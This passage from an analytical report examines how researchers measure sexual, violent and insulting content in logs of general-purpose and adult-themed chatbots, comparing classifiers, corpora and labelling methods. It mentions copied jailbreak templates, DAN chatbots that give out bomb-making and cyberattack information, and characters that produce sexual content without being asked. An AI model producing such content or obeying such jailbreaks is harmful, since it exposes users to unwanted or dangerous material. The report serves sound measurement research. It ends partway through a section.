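The Qwen model has two scores because it sorts messages into safe, unsafe and "controversial". Counting the controversial messages as harmful lowers its score on ToxicChat but raises it from 76.0 to 91.4 on Aegis, another test set. The model's answers are the same either way, so the gap of about 15 points on Aegis comes entirely from how the controversial messages are counted. The 82.8 slightly overstates how well the model would do on new conversations, because someone labelling them would not know in advance which way of counting fits.

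### Thresholds and rare events

*Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) compared eight current models on a purpose-built set of English requests and replies. At their ordinary settings, the models wrongly flagged between 4.8% and 29.3% of the safe requests. A researcher who used one of these models without adjusting it and counted the flags could therefore get very different rates from the same conversations, depending on the model chosen.

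The team then adjusted each model's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe requests. With these thresholds, the models caught between 40.4% and 78.6% of harmful requests, and the team's own model caught the most. It caught 86.5% of the harmful requests for sexual content, 85.0% of those involving hate or harassment, and 77.1% of those involving violence.

For some models, a small change in the limit greatly changed the share of harmful requests they caught. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash caught 46.6% at the 5% limit and 87.3% at 10%. Models that reason before answering tend to give scores very close to 0 or 1, so a slight shift in the threshold can change the labels of many messages.

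Precision also depends on how common harmful messages are. Almost half the requests in this test set are harmful. With recall of 78.6% and a 5% false-flag rate, about 93% of the best model's flags on requests would be correct. If the same model were run on 10,000 real messages, of which 100 were harmful, it would catch about 79 of them and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so only 14% of its flags would be correct. This is one reason not to apply a precision figure from a test set to real logs. Ovalle and colleagues advise using a labelled sample of one's own conversations to choose a threshold.

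### Turns, sessions, days and repeated prompts

Counting flagged sessions instead of flagged turns can inflate the rate of false alarms as well as the rate of real cases. If a classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless turns, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one turn in 64% of harmless sessions with 20 turns. In practice, errors tend to cluster, since a long horror story may trigger the same false alarm repeatedly. The true figure would therefore be lower than 64%, but still well above 5%.

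When flagged content is counted by day, a person who has ten sessions in a day and swears in only one of them still has the whole day flagged. The LMSYS release has no user identifiers, so nobody can use it to calculate rates per person or per person per day. Zheng and colleagues called a conversation unsafe if the classifier flagged any message in it, and about 5% of conversations qualified. That figure does not distinguish the user's messages from the chatbot's.

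Repeated prompts also distort counts. In Zeng and colleagues' data, 37.4% of flagged turns exactly duplicate an earlier flagged turn. The 6,403 jailbreaking flags come from only 2,199 distinct texts, and one template accounts for 191 of them. Zheng and colleagues also noticed groups of near-identical prompts that may have come from scripts. A company planning its moderation workload would want to count every copy, but doing so could overstate how many people behave this way, because a single script can send many prompts.

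### Missing context and disputed labels

A judge that sees some of the earlier conversation can still lack context it needs. Moore and colleagues supplied three earlier messages, but a role-play may have begun before them.

Whether it helps to read the other side of the conversation depends on what the label is meant to capture. When Lin and colleagues added the chatbot's reply to the user's message, F1 for detecting toxic prompts rose only from 72.1 to 72.6. But *CourtGuard* (2026), which re-examined ToxicChat's labels, traces many of its disagreements with them to replies that were missing or in which the chatbot refused. Neither label is wrong in these cases, because the original label records that the user asked for something toxic, while a judge looking for harm in the reply will call the exchange safe.

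Berlin and Swanda avoid this confusion by giving each whole conversation two labels, one for harmful intent and one for harmful content. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a colleague and the chatbot refuses, the conversation is labelled only for harmful intent. If a user asks for a summary of a forum thread and the summary repeats abuse from it, only the harmful content label applies. The two labels nearly separate solicitation from unprompted output, but because they cover the whole conversation, they do not record whether the user or the chatbot introduced the harmful material.

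They also tested how much the wording of a definition matters. Six language models labelled real ChatGPT conversations for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime. With one-paragraph definitions, pairs of models disagreed on between 2 and 66 conversations per 1,000, depending on the models and the category. With the long definitions, the rate fell below 3 per 1,000 for the strongest models, while a small model did much worse. On a separate set of test prompts, three language models were unanimous more often than three people using the same long definitions. For harassment, the people disagreed on 43 prompts per 1,000 and the models on 38. The gap was much larger for non-violent crime, where the people disagreed on 301 per 1,000 and the models on 84.

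Labels can be consistent and still be wrong for a given question. The long definitions reduced disagreement partly by excluding whole classes of conversation, including fiction without a real target and hostility towards the AI. A model that followed them perfectly would find no harassment in a session where a user just insulted the chatbot. Such labels may suit a company looking for threats to real people, but they are useless for studying how users treat chatbots.

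Disputed labels also affect the tools' scores. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another moderation model, reports that some of the model's false flags were plain errors, set off by figurative language such as "punish" or "burn it down". Others were prompts about covert poisoning or lethal methods that the test set had marked safe. The developers have an interest in blaming the test set, but flagging a question about covert poisoning seems defensible.

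Labellers agree more about overt harm than about subtle harm. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues asked six language models whether English replies were safe, the models' agreement (alpha) was 0.60 for prompts about violence, crime and similar subjects, and −0.04 for prompts about advice and automated decisions in areas such as finance. The first group was probably easier to label because the chatbot had mostly refused those prompts, and refusals are easy to recognise. Much of the control and manipulation that Zhang and colleagues recorded on Replika has no such obvious marker.

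## How common it is in logs of general-purpose chatbots

Researchers outside the chatbot companies cannot draw a random sample of what people type to ChatGPT or Claude, so they rely on free websites that record visitors' conversations with permission and on conversations that users have made public. The companies have much fuller logs but have published little about the sexual, violent or insulting content in them. Published rates therefore depend on who visited a website or shared a link, as well as on the chatbot and the classifier. The rates below are shares of text that a classifier flagged, with no correction for false flags or missed cases.

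### Free websites that record conversations

Zheng and colleagues ran a website where anyone could talk to 25 language models without paying or registering. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from the site, held from April to August 2023. Visitors accepted terms of use that allowed their conversations to be released. They could talk to one model or to two side by side, and the site published rankings of the models, so it probably attracted people who wanted to test them. The team tried to remove conversations containing personal information but deliberately kept the offensive ones.

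OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged at least one message in 54,427 conversations, or 5.4%. It flagged sexual content in 3.4% of all conversations, harassment in 2.1%, violence in 0.9% and hate in 0.4%, and a conversation could count in several categories. These totals combine the two sides, but Zheng and colleagues also give separate counts for seven of the models, from which one can calculate these rates:

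| Model | Conversations | With flagged user text | With flagged chatbot text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 490,712 | 3.2% | 2.7% |
| Alpaca-13B | 62,469 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
| Vicuna-33B | 31,111 | 22.8% | 21.6% |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 29,971 | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 7,578 | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4 | 7,304 | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Claude 2 | 2,241 | 3.5% | 0.8% |
| **All seven** | **631,386** | **4.4%** | **3.6%** |

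Zheng and colleagues call the flagged user conversations jailbreak "attempts" and the flagged chatbot conversations "successes". Those names are too strong, since a flagged message may be an insult or a plain request for erotica.

How often chatbots produced flagged text depended heavily on the model. Llama-2-13B-chat produced it in 53 conversations, while its users wrote it in 831. Vicuna-33B produced it in 6,721 conversations, and its users wrote it in 7,083. Vicuna was the website's default and had no safety training, so the overall chatbot rate mostly reflects an early open model that few people use today. The counts include repeated prompts, which may explain the unusually high user rate for Vicuna-33B.

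For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) offered the public free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for their conversations. Visitors needed no account but had to agree twice that the researchers could publish what they wrote. The team collected just over a million conversations from about 205,000 IP addresses between April 2023 and the end of April 2024. About three quarters were with versions of GPT-3.5 and the rest with GPT-4. The largest groups of users were in the United States (22%), Russia (16%) and China (10%).

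People used the two websites differently. Coding and software were the most common subjects in LMSYS-Chat-1M. In a sample from WildChat, 62% of opening messages in English asked for help with writing, including creative writing, and 7% concerned code. A website that attracts people who want stories will probably receive more requests for sexual or violent stories.

OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of WildChat's user turns and 5.18% of its chatbot turns. Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user turns and 3.91% of chatbot turns. At least one of the two classifiers flagged 10.46% of user turns, but both flagged only 3.73%. Zhao and colleagues read examples that only one classifier had flagged and judged most of them toxic. They were checking for toxic content of any kind, which is a much broader category than attacks on the chatbot.

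Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user turns in WildChat that OpenAI's classifier flagged, or about 5.4% of all user turns. A separate breakdown gives a slightly higher rate for sexual content (5.93%) and much lower rates for violence (0.79%), harassment (0.70%) and hate (0.14%). WildChat's high overall rate therefore mainly reflects sexual content and is weak evidence of how often people insult chatbots.

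Zhao and colleagues suspect that anonymity attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a service that requires an account. They also note that people had posted the website's address in several Reddit communities. Both could make the rates higher than in ordinary ChatGPT use.

The seven most prominent copied jailbreak prompts appeared 9,845 times, which is less than 4% of the user turns that at least one classifier flagged. One of them, a template for sexually explicit stories, appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users. These counts exclude those users' later messages, so the templates' full influence could be greater.

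In April and May 2023 the classifiers flagged a larger share of chatbot turns than of user turns. After June the chatbot rate dropped sharply below the user rate and continued to decline. Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop to an update that OpenAI made on 27 June. They also suspended their GPT-4 service from July to October for lack of money, so the mix of models changed at about the same time. GPT-4's absence cannot fully explain the decline, because the chatbot rate kept falling after GPT-4 returned.

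### Conversations that users shared by link

Several chatbot services let users create a public link to a conversation. *ShareChat*, first released in December 2025, searched the Internet Archive for such links and collected 142,808 conversations from five services. Of these, 72% came from ChatGPT and less than 1% from Claude. The conversations that have dates run from April 2023 to October 2025.

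People usually decide to share a link after the conversation, so they were not writing for researchers. This is an advantage over the free websites, where everyone knew their words might become public. But people may keep embarrassing conversations private and share those that are funny or shocking. *ShareChat* treats its relatively low rates as a sign that users filter what they share.

The collection's results per conversation appear below. In each pair, the first figure is Detoxify's and the second is OpenAI's.

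| Service | Conversations | Flagged user text | Flagged chatbot text | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 102,740 | 10.7% / 7.5% | 3.1% / 6.0% | 11.6% / 10.2% |
| Perplexity | 17,305 | 3.7% / 1.7% | 0.7% / 2.2% | 3.9% / 3.0% |
| Grok | 14,415 | 11.0% / 7.1% | 5.2% / 8.1% | 12.9% / 11.0% |
| Gemini | 7,402 | 10.1% / 7.9% | 2.9% / 6.3% | 10.6% / 10.3% |
| Claude | 946 | 10.2% / 6.1% | 4.8% / 5.2% | 11.1% / 7.7% |
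| **All five** | **142,808** | **9.7% / 6.8%** | **3.0% / 5.8%** | **10.6% / 9.4%** |

Perplexity's low rates probably reflect its use as a search engine, since 63% of its user messages ask for information. The other four services differ much less from one another, and their data cover different periods, so small gaps in their rates may not reflect differences between the chatbots.

How much of the flagged text appears to come from users rather than chatbots depends heavily on the classifier. Detoxify flagged user text in more than three times as many conversations as it flagged chatbot text, while the difference with OpenAI's classifier was less than a fifth. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of user turns and 1.6% of chatbot turns, but OpenAI's classifier flagged a larger share of chatbot turns (3.2%) than of user turns (2.9%).

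The table also shows roughly how often both sides of a conversation had flagged text. OpenAI's classifier flagged both the user and the chatbot in 3.2% of conversations (6.8 + 5.8 − 9.4), only the user in 3.6% and only the chatbot in 2.6%. Detoxify flagged both in 2.1%, only the user in 7.6% and only the chatbot in 0.9%.

Even the 2.6% is not a rate of unprompted output, since some of these users may have asked for explicit text in mild words.

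Within each service, conversations in which the user's messages scored higher also tended to have higher-scoring replies. The rank correlation between the two sides' average scores was about 0.45 on Perplexity and as high as 0.66 on ChatGPT, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. *ShareChat* calls this mirroring, but the same correlation would appear if chatbots followed users, if users followed chatbots, or if both were discussing the same violent topic, such as a film.

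#### Why Claude and Grok each come first on one measure

Messages in the Claude conversations have the highest average Detoxify score (0.041), followed by Grok (0.026), but Grok has the largest share of conversations with flagged text. The two rankings can differ because every high-scoring message raises the average, while a conversation with 20 flagged messages counts only once towards the share.

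A small number of Claude conversations seem to contain a lot of flagged text. Detoxify flagged 6.4% of Claude's replies, or about 240, from only about 45 conversations. That is an average of at least five flagged replies per affected conversation, compared with about two across the whole collection.

Claude's average Detoxify score comes from only 946 conversations, so a few long ones can easily change it. These conversations contain 7,455 scored messages, and about 115 messages with scores close to 1 would raise the average from Grok's level to Claude's.

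The Claude conversations also score much higher than Grok's for obscenity (0.030 against 0.012), but have the lowest score of the five services for identity attack. A few sexually explicit or profane conversations would explain this pattern better than widespread hostility would. OpenAI's classifier flagged 2.7% of user turns and 3.1% of chatbot turns in the Claude conversations, slightly below the averages for the collection. The high Detoxify average is therefore poor evidence that Claude is more toxic than Grok.

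#### A larger collection from 2026

*sharetrawl*, which extends ShareChat and receives weekly updates, held 244,484 shared conversations from nine services on 9 September 2026. It is the best public source on recent models because 104,778 of those conversations date from 2026. A cheap language model screened the conversations, and Claude Opus 4.8 then assigned harm scores to those that passed the screen, flagging 6.15% of the conversations.

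Most of the flagged conversations involve misinformation. Opus gave that label to 12,564 of the 14,998, the sexual label to 1,921, the main hate and harassment label to 2,424, and the violence label to 503. The last three are about 0.8%, 1.0% and 0.2% of all scored conversations. These rates are not directly comparable with ShareChat's because the judge and the categories differ. Automatic screening also removes child-safety material before each release.

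Grok again had the highest rate, with 10.4% of its conversations flagged, compared with 7.3% for Claude and 4.1% for ChatGPT. Because misinformation is by far the most common label, this ranking does not show which service has the most sexual, violent or insulting content. The published turn rates also do not separate user turns from chatbot turns.

*sharetrawl* also mentions WildChat-4.8M, a later release with conversations up to July 2025. The WildChat rates above apply only to the earlier million conversations.

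### WildChat compared with a chit-chat app

*Temporal Dynamics of Harmful Speech in Chatbot–User Dialogues*, published in December 2025, compares English-language user messages from WildChat and SimSimi. It does not cover the chatbots' replies. The WildChat sample has about 611,000 messages from five English-speaking countries, and the SimSimi sample has about 8.7 million from four, sent between 2019 and 2022. For each Perspective attribute, the table gives the share of messages that scored at least 0.7, the study's threshold.

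| Attribute | WildChat users | SimSimi users |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.83% | 4.02% |
| Profanity | 0.48% | 2.98% |
| Insult | 0.06% | 0.55% |
| Threat | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Identity attack | 0.02% | 0.08% |
| **Published total** | **1.39%** | **7.72%** |

Because the labels overlap, the totals count some messages more than once. The share of messages with at least one label must lie between the largest single rate and the total. That is 0.83% to 1.39% for WildChat and 4.02% to 7.72% for SimSimi. The shares are probably near the bottom of these ranges, since a profane or insulting message will often score high for toxicity too.

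SimSimi's users sent more messages of this kind, with a nearly fivefold difference on the toxicity attribute alone. But the comparison does not show how much of this difference is due to SimSimi being a playful chatbot. WildChat's users knew that researchers were recording them, while SimSimi's users chatted anonymously in an ordinary app. The SimSimi messages are also older. In addition, SimSimi lets users teach it replies, which could encourage them to test how rude they can make it.

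WildChat's rate is far lower here than in the original study, where OpenAI's classifier flagged 6.05% of user turns. The samples differ, but much of the gap probably comes from using different detectors. Most of the OpenAI classifier's flags were for sexual content, which the Perspective attributes largely don't cover.

The comparison also reports that harmful messages peak at "dawn", between midnight and six in the morning. Starting with dawn, the SimSimi figures for the five parts of the day are 2.61%, 0.87%, 1.22%, 1.70% and 1.32%. If these were rates within each period, the rate for the whole day would be a weighted average of them and could not exceed 2.61%. But they add up to exactly the whole-day rate of 7.72%. The WildChat figures, which include 0.45% at dawn, likewise add up to 1.39%.

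They must therefore be shares of all the day's messages. About a third of the harmful labels on SimSimi fall at dawn, but if a third of all messages do too, the risk is no higher then. Dawn also lasts six hours, while "night", from nine to midnight, lasts three, and SimSimi has almost the same number of harmful labels per hour in both. The published figures do not show that people are more abusive at dawn, so they only weakly support the study's suggestion of stricter filters at that time.

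### What companies have published

Private logs could avoid many of these problems. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) uses OpenAI's logs. The researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and June 2025, and a language model sorted the messages by topic so that no researcher read them.

The study does not measure sexual, violent or insulting content. None of its 24 topics is specific to such content, so a request for erotica would probably count as writing fiction. The closest topic, games and role play, accounts for 0.4% of messages, but that figure includes harmless games and leaves out explicit stories.

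An estimate of harmful content based on this sample would also be too low. Chatterji and colleagues excluded deleted conversations, banned accounts, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, and users who had opted out of sharing their messages for training. Users may be especially likely to delete sexual conversations, and OpenAI may have banned some of the people who most often broke its rules.

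ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so even a rate of one in a thousand would be 18 million a week.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that romantic and sexual role-play together made up less than 0.1% of conversations on Claude's free and Pro plans. The company sampled about 4.5 million conversations from 6 to 18 April 2025.

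Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) defines sexual role-play narrowly, as interactive scenes with detailed descriptions of sexual acts or fantasies. The study excluded requests for non-interactive stories and any role-play with fewer than four user messages, so a user who gave up after Claude refused twice would not be counted. It did not measure violent or insulting content.

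Three people checked the language model's labels on 100 conversations, and the model matched their choice of conversation type 84.3% of the time. That is reasonable for common types such as advice and coaching. But it is weak evidence of how well the model labels role-play, because 100 ordinary conversations would probably include no role-play, which occurs in fewer than one in a thousand.

Anthropic attributes the low figure to Claude's training, which discourages romantic and sexual role-play, and warns that services built for role-play may have very different figures. The figure is plausible for an assistant that forbids explicit material, but it should not be applied to chatbots in general.

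Anthropic's follow-up, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), found that people asked for personal guidance in about 6% of a random sample of a million conversations. It focuses on what they wanted advice about and how often Claude praised or agreed with them too readily, so its main figures do not update the 2025 estimate for role-play.

Outside researchers may eventually be able to choose what to study in such logs. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside research institutions design and run studies of Claude's usage data through its own analysis tool. Anthropic acknowledges that the analyses companies publish often address the companies' own questions, and argues that public datasets lean towards casual use.

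### Which rates can be compared

The table leaves out the company studies and *sharetrawl*, which do not give separate rates of harmful text for users and chatbots. Detoxify's threshold is 0.1 throughout.

| Corpus | Date | Models | Unit | Detector | User rate | Chatbot rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS-Chat-1M, all English | Apr–Aug 2023 | 25, mostly Vicuna | Turn | OpenAI | 3.65% | Not given |
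| LMSYS-Chat-1M, sample of 1,000 | Apr–Aug 2023 | 25, mostly Vicuna | Turn | OpenAI | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Turn | OpenAI | 6.05% | 5.18% |
| *ShareChat* | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | Five services | Turn | OpenAI | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| WildChat | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | Turn | Detoxify | 8.12% | 3.91% |
| *ShareChat* | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | Five services | Turn | Detoxify | 4.1% | 1.6% |
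| LMSYS-Chat-1M, seven models | Apr–Aug 2023 | Mostly Vicuna | Conversation | OpenAI | 4.4% | 3.6% |
| *ShareChat* | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | Five services | Conversation | OpenAI | 6.8% | 5.8% |
| *ShareChat* | Apr 2023–Oct 2025 | Five services | Conversation | Detoxify | 9.7% | 3.0% |
| WildChat, five countries | Apr 2023–Apr 2024 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 | User message | Perspective, 0.7 | 0.83–1.39% | Not measured |
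| SimSimi, four countries | 2019–2022 | SimSimi | User message | Perspective, 0.7 | 4.02–7.72% | Not measured |

Rates are comparable only when they use the same unit and the same detector. The two per-turn Detoxify rows can be compared, although ShareChat's covers only the languages that Detoxify supports, about 73% of its messages. Detoxify flagged much less text in ShareChat's shared conversations than in WildChat, in both user and chatbot turns. The two Perspective rows can also be compared, subject to the differences between WildChat and SimSimi.

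OpenAI's rates per turn are roughly comparable, but the company updated its classifier during these years. WildChat's are the highest for both users and chatbots. *ShareChat* says its user rates are considerably lower than WildChat's and LMSYS-Chat-1M's. For LMSYS-Chat-1M, it uses the 3.08% that Zhao and colleagues calculated from a sample of 1,000, where chance alone could change the result by most of a percentage point. The 3.65% from Zeng and colleagues is a better basis for comparison because it covers all the English user turns, though it omits other languages.

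OpenAI's rates per conversation are harder to compare, because conversations average 4.6 exchanges in ShareChat and 2.0 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. This difference in length is probably why ShareChat has the lower user rate per turn but the higher user rate per conversation.

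## Public conversations with adult-themed chatbots on FlowGPT

General-purpose chatbots discourage explicit material, so their logs contain relatively few sexual or violent exchanges. On FlowGPT, many creators publish chatbots specifically for such exchanges. Li and colleagues studied these chatbots by asking them what they could do and by labelling sessions that users had made public.

### The chatbots and the sessions

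FlowGPT personalises its search results, so the researchers searched for "NSFW" from four accounts on 22 May 2024. Two accounts had more than a month of chats with NSFW chatbots, and two were new. The searches found 950 different chatbots. The researchers dropped any with fewer than 1,000 conversations, a non-English description, a broken link or no NSFW tag. This left 376 chatbots by 190 creators.

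These chatbots are fairly popular, averaging about 70,000 conversations each, or some 26 million altogether. Only 160 of them had any public sessions, and the researchers collected 307 sessions, about one for every 86,000 conversations. The researchers report results by type of chatbot but not by language model, although FlowGPT offers several models.

| Type | Chatbots | What it does |
|---|---|---|
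| AI character | 279 | Plays somebody with a personality, usually in a set scene |
| Story generator | 63 | Writes adult stories or runs adult text games |
| DAN ("Do Anything Now") | 21 | Claims to answer any request without restrictions |
| Image generator | 15 | Makes explicit images from a description |

Two chatbots each belong to two types, so the numbers add up to 378. The summary at the start of the paper's results swaps the counts for DAN chatbots and image generators. The numbers above match the paper's detailed descriptions and its later analysis of 15 image generators.

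About 41% of the characters came from anime, games, mythology or internet subcultures. Another 23% had an occupation, such as nurse or teacher, and 21% played a partner or family member. Another 9% had little identity beyond being sexually available or submissive.

### What the characters offered

Because the creators' instructions were hidden, the researchers asked each of the 279 characters who it was and what it could do with them. They sorted the answers to the second question as follows:

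| What the character offered | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday activities or adventures, with nothing sexual | 107 | 38.4% |
| Flirting or sexual hints | 92 | 33.0% |
| Explicitly sexual activities | 69 | 24.7% |
| Rejection, from indifference to hostility | 11 | 3.9% |

Fifty-eight percent of the characters offered flirting or sex in answer to a nonsexual question. In one respect this is better evidence about the chatbots than the public sessions are, because every character received the same question and its wording cannot have caused the sexual offers. The offers probably came mainly from the creators' instructions, though Li and colleagues did not ask the same language models the question without a persona.

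A list of possible activities does not show how a character will behave once a scene begins. A character that suggests swimming and video games may become sexual three messages later, and one that offers sex may wait for the user to accept. The researchers note that some chatbots tagged NSFW offered no explicit content at first, and that users might have to ask for it.

Many creators also used avatars to signal what to expect. Google's image moderation tool rated 75 of the 376 avatars (19.9%) as likely or very likely to be adult images. Microsoft's tool gave 52 of the 376 (13.8%) one of its two highest scores for sexual content. Users could see the avatars in the search results before opening a chat.

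### How the researchers labelled the sessions

Li and colleagues merged each side's messages into a single record per session, then drew 90 sessions at random and coded them by hand in three rounds of 30. Two people labelled every record separately and then settled their differences.

The researchers started from the 13 types of harmful content in the typology by Banko and colleagues. They merged insults with identity attacks, then kept only the types that appeared in more than 5% of records: sexual aggression, threats of violence and insults. This threshold suits a study of common content, but it leaves out some of the most serious material. The coders found child sexual abuse material in two user records and one chatbot record, but the later results have no separate count for it.

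The name "sexual aggression" is also misleading. The researchers did not judge consent, so the label includes consensual erotic exchanges. Elsewhere in the paper, they mostly call it sexual content.

They then wrote instructions for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to label all 307 sessions. They used part of the hand-coded sample to improve the instructions and kept the rest for testing. The table shows agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect.

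| Comparison | Side | Sexual | Violence | Insult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, third round | User | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| | Chatbot | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| People and GPT-4o-mini, sessions used to improve the instructions | User | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| | Chatbot | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| People and GPT-4o-mini, test sessions | User | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| | Chatbot | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.43 |

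The human coders agreed well with each other, but the model often disagreed with them. Its lowest test scores were for violence (0.24) and insults (0.43) in chatbot text. The 0.24 is imprecise, since the coders found only six violent chatbot records in all 90 sessions. The test sessions contained at most those six, and changing the label on one or two could change the score a lot. Still, nothing else in the study suggests that the model's labels for these categories are reliable.

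The researchers use 0.6 as the threshold for substantial agreement and acknowledge that the model fell below it for violence and insults in chatbot text. The model also fell below it for insults and, narrowly, sexual content (0.59) in user text. The shortfall on sexual content in user text matters because any claim that a chatbot became sexual on its own depends on correctly labelling the user's messages as not sexual.

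As a second check, the researchers ran Google's text moderation tool on the same records and counted a type of content as present if its score was at least 0.5. They don't report agreement scores between Google's tool and the human coders, so when the two tools disagree, readers can't directly tell from the study which is closer to a human reading.

### How often each side used such language

The hand-coded sample does allow a rough comparison, since the researchers chose it at random from the same sessions.

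| Content | Side | People, 90 sessions | GPT-4o-mini, 307 sessions | Google, 307 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | User | 37.8% | 47.2% | 39.4% |
| | Chatbot | 54.4% | 64.2% | 44.3% |
| Violence | User | 10.0% | 20.5% | 14.3% |
| | Chatbot | 6.7% | 18.9% | 4.9% |
| Insult | User | 18.9% | 12.4% | 11.7% |
| | Chatbot | 12.2% | 12.1% | 3.9% |

GPT-4o-mini found violence in chatbot text nearly three times as often as the people did. Such a large gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The model may have counted violent description in general while the people looked for threats, or it may have made mistakes. Google's figure was much closer to the human one. For insults in chatbot text, GPT-4o-mini matched the human rate, while Google found about a third as many.

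Despite these differences, all three methods found sexual content more often in chatbot outputs than in user prompts, and violence and insults more often in user prompts, though with GPT-4o-mini the difference for insults was only one session. Chatbots usually write more text than users do, which could explain some of the difference in sexual content but not why violence and insults were more common in user prompts.

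According to the paper's conclusion, more than 40% of the chats contain sexual content, but its figures support a higher number. The user, the chatbot or both produced sexual content in 70% of sessions according to GPT-4o-mini and in 56% according to Google.

#### Violence in stories and violence in instructions

The violence varied with the type of chatbot. Users of AI characters described fights, torture and killings, while users of DAN chatbots asked for dangerous information. Among the DAN sessions that GPT-4o-mini flagged for violence, two concerned making bombs, one contained instructions for hurting somebody and one concerned a cyberattack.

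GPT-4o-mini flagged violence in 12 of the 39 DAN chatbot records, and Google's tool flagged none. Perhaps Google's tool responds mainly to descriptions of people being hurt, which technical instructions may not contain.

### How often the chatbot matched the user

Li and colleagues report that, by GPT-4o-mini's labels, 30.0% of all sessions had no sexual content, 22.8% had it only from the chatbot, 5.9% only from the user, and 41.4% from both. By Google's labels, the same four shares were 44.0%, 16.6%, 11.7% and 27.7%.

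These shares do not directly show how a chatbot's language varied with the user's. For that, one has to separate the sessions in which the user wrote something sexual from those in which the user did not. GPT-4o-mini found no sexual text from the user in 30.0% + 22.8% = 52.8% of sessions. The chatbot wrote something sexual in 22.8 of those 52.8 percentage points, which is 43%. The same calculation for every type of content, converted to numbers of sessions, gives:

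| Content | Detector | Chatbot used it when the user did not | Chatbot used it when the user did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | GPT-4o-mini | 70 of 162 (43%) | 127 of 145 (88%) |
| | Google | 51 of 186 (27%) | 85 of 121 (70%) |
| Violence | GPT-4o-mini | 22 of 244 (9%) | 36 of 63 (57%) |
| | Google | 8 of 263 (3%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
| Insult | GPT-4o-mini | 21 of 269 (8%) | 16 of 38 (42%) |
| | Google | 10 of 271 (4%) | 2 of 36 (6%) |

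The two tools gave different figures for sexual content but a similar pattern. The chatbot's text was sexual in most sessions where the user's was, and in a large minority of the others. It was at least twice as likely to be sexual when the user's text was.

In sessions where the chatbot wrote something sexual, the user had written nothing sexual in 36% based on GPT-4o-mini's labels and 38% based on Google's. The two figures are close even though Google flagged far fewer chatbot records.

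Estimates of how often chatbots matched users' violence or insults depend on the labeling tool. In sessions where the user's text was violent, GPT-4o-mini labeled the chatbot's text violent more than half the time, while Google's tool did so less than one time in six. Where the user's text was insulting, the figures were 42% and 6%. Google's 6% represents only two sessions, and its tool also labeled the chatbot's text insulting in 4% of the sessions where the user's was not.

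Some replies are hard to label as violent or nonviolent. In one story, a user imagined that the other characters would be shot if they did not leave the user alone. The chatbot wrote that the characters were frightened and nodded in silence. It accepted the threat and built on it but described no violence.

Errors in labelling the users' text would also change the results. Suppose GPT-4o-mini missed sexual text in 16 of the 162 user records it labelled as not sexual, and the chatbot's text was sexual in 14 of those 16 sessions, roughly the 88% found elsewhere. The 43% would then fall to 56 of 146, or 38%. Some chatbots also supplied more than one session, so the sessions are not fully independent and all these percentages are less certain than the session counts suggest.

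### Whether the chatbots started it

Li and colleagues say that in about a fifth of the conversations the chatbots were "actively generating sexual content" though the user had written nothing explicit. This fits their counts reasonably well. They add that some chatbots appear to do this regardless of what the user intends, which goes beyond their evidence because they labelled what users wrote and did not measure what users intended.

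Merging the messages also makes it impossible to count how often each side introduced sexual text first. GPT-4o-mini found sexual text only from the chatbot in 70 of the 307 sessions, so the chatbot must have gone first in those. It found such text from both sides in another 127, where either could have gone first. Even if every label is right, the chatbot therefore went first in between 70 and 197 sessions (23% to 64%), and the user in between 18 and 145 (6% to 47%). With Google's labels, the ranges are 17% to 44% for the chatbot and 12% to 39% for the user. The chatbot's and user's ranges overlap under both sets of labels, so either side could have gone first more often.

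A chatbot may also be the first to use explicit words when the user already wanted a sexual scene, and every user in the study had chosen a chatbot with the NSFW tag. One story generator, EroticaGPT, greeted users by asking for a prompt to start creating erotica together. If a user replied "two rivals at a chess tournament" and received a sex scene, the labels would show sexual content only from the chatbot, even though the user had asked for it.

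Story generators probably often produced sexual content in sessions where the user did not. GPT-4o-mini found sexual content in 76% of story generators' records and 54% of their users' records, a gap of 22 percentage points. Google found a gap of 20 points. For AI characters, the gap was 19 points according to GPT-4o-mini but less than 5 according to Google. The study does not break down the four patterns by chatbot type, so the share of "only the chatbot" sessions that came from story generators is unknown.

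The tag is weaker evidence of what a user wanted from a character. Of the characters the researchers questioned, 38% offered only ordinary activities, so a user could reasonably have expected an adventure that might turn sexual later or not at all. Opening an adult-themed chatbot also does not mean accepting every act it might describe. Li and colleagues argue that these services need better ways for users to give and refuse consent, which seems right even if most users in this sample got what they wanted.

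Users also chose which sessions to publish. FlowGPT presents public chats partly as examples of what a chatbot can do, and Li and colleagues point out that these chats can show other people how to obtain erotic replies. Users may therefore have preferred to publish sessions in which the chatbot cooperated, which would raise the 88% and the 70%. Users who received unwanted sexual replies might have published the sessions as complaints or kept them private, so the 43% and the 27% could be too high or too low.

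#### The missing greetings

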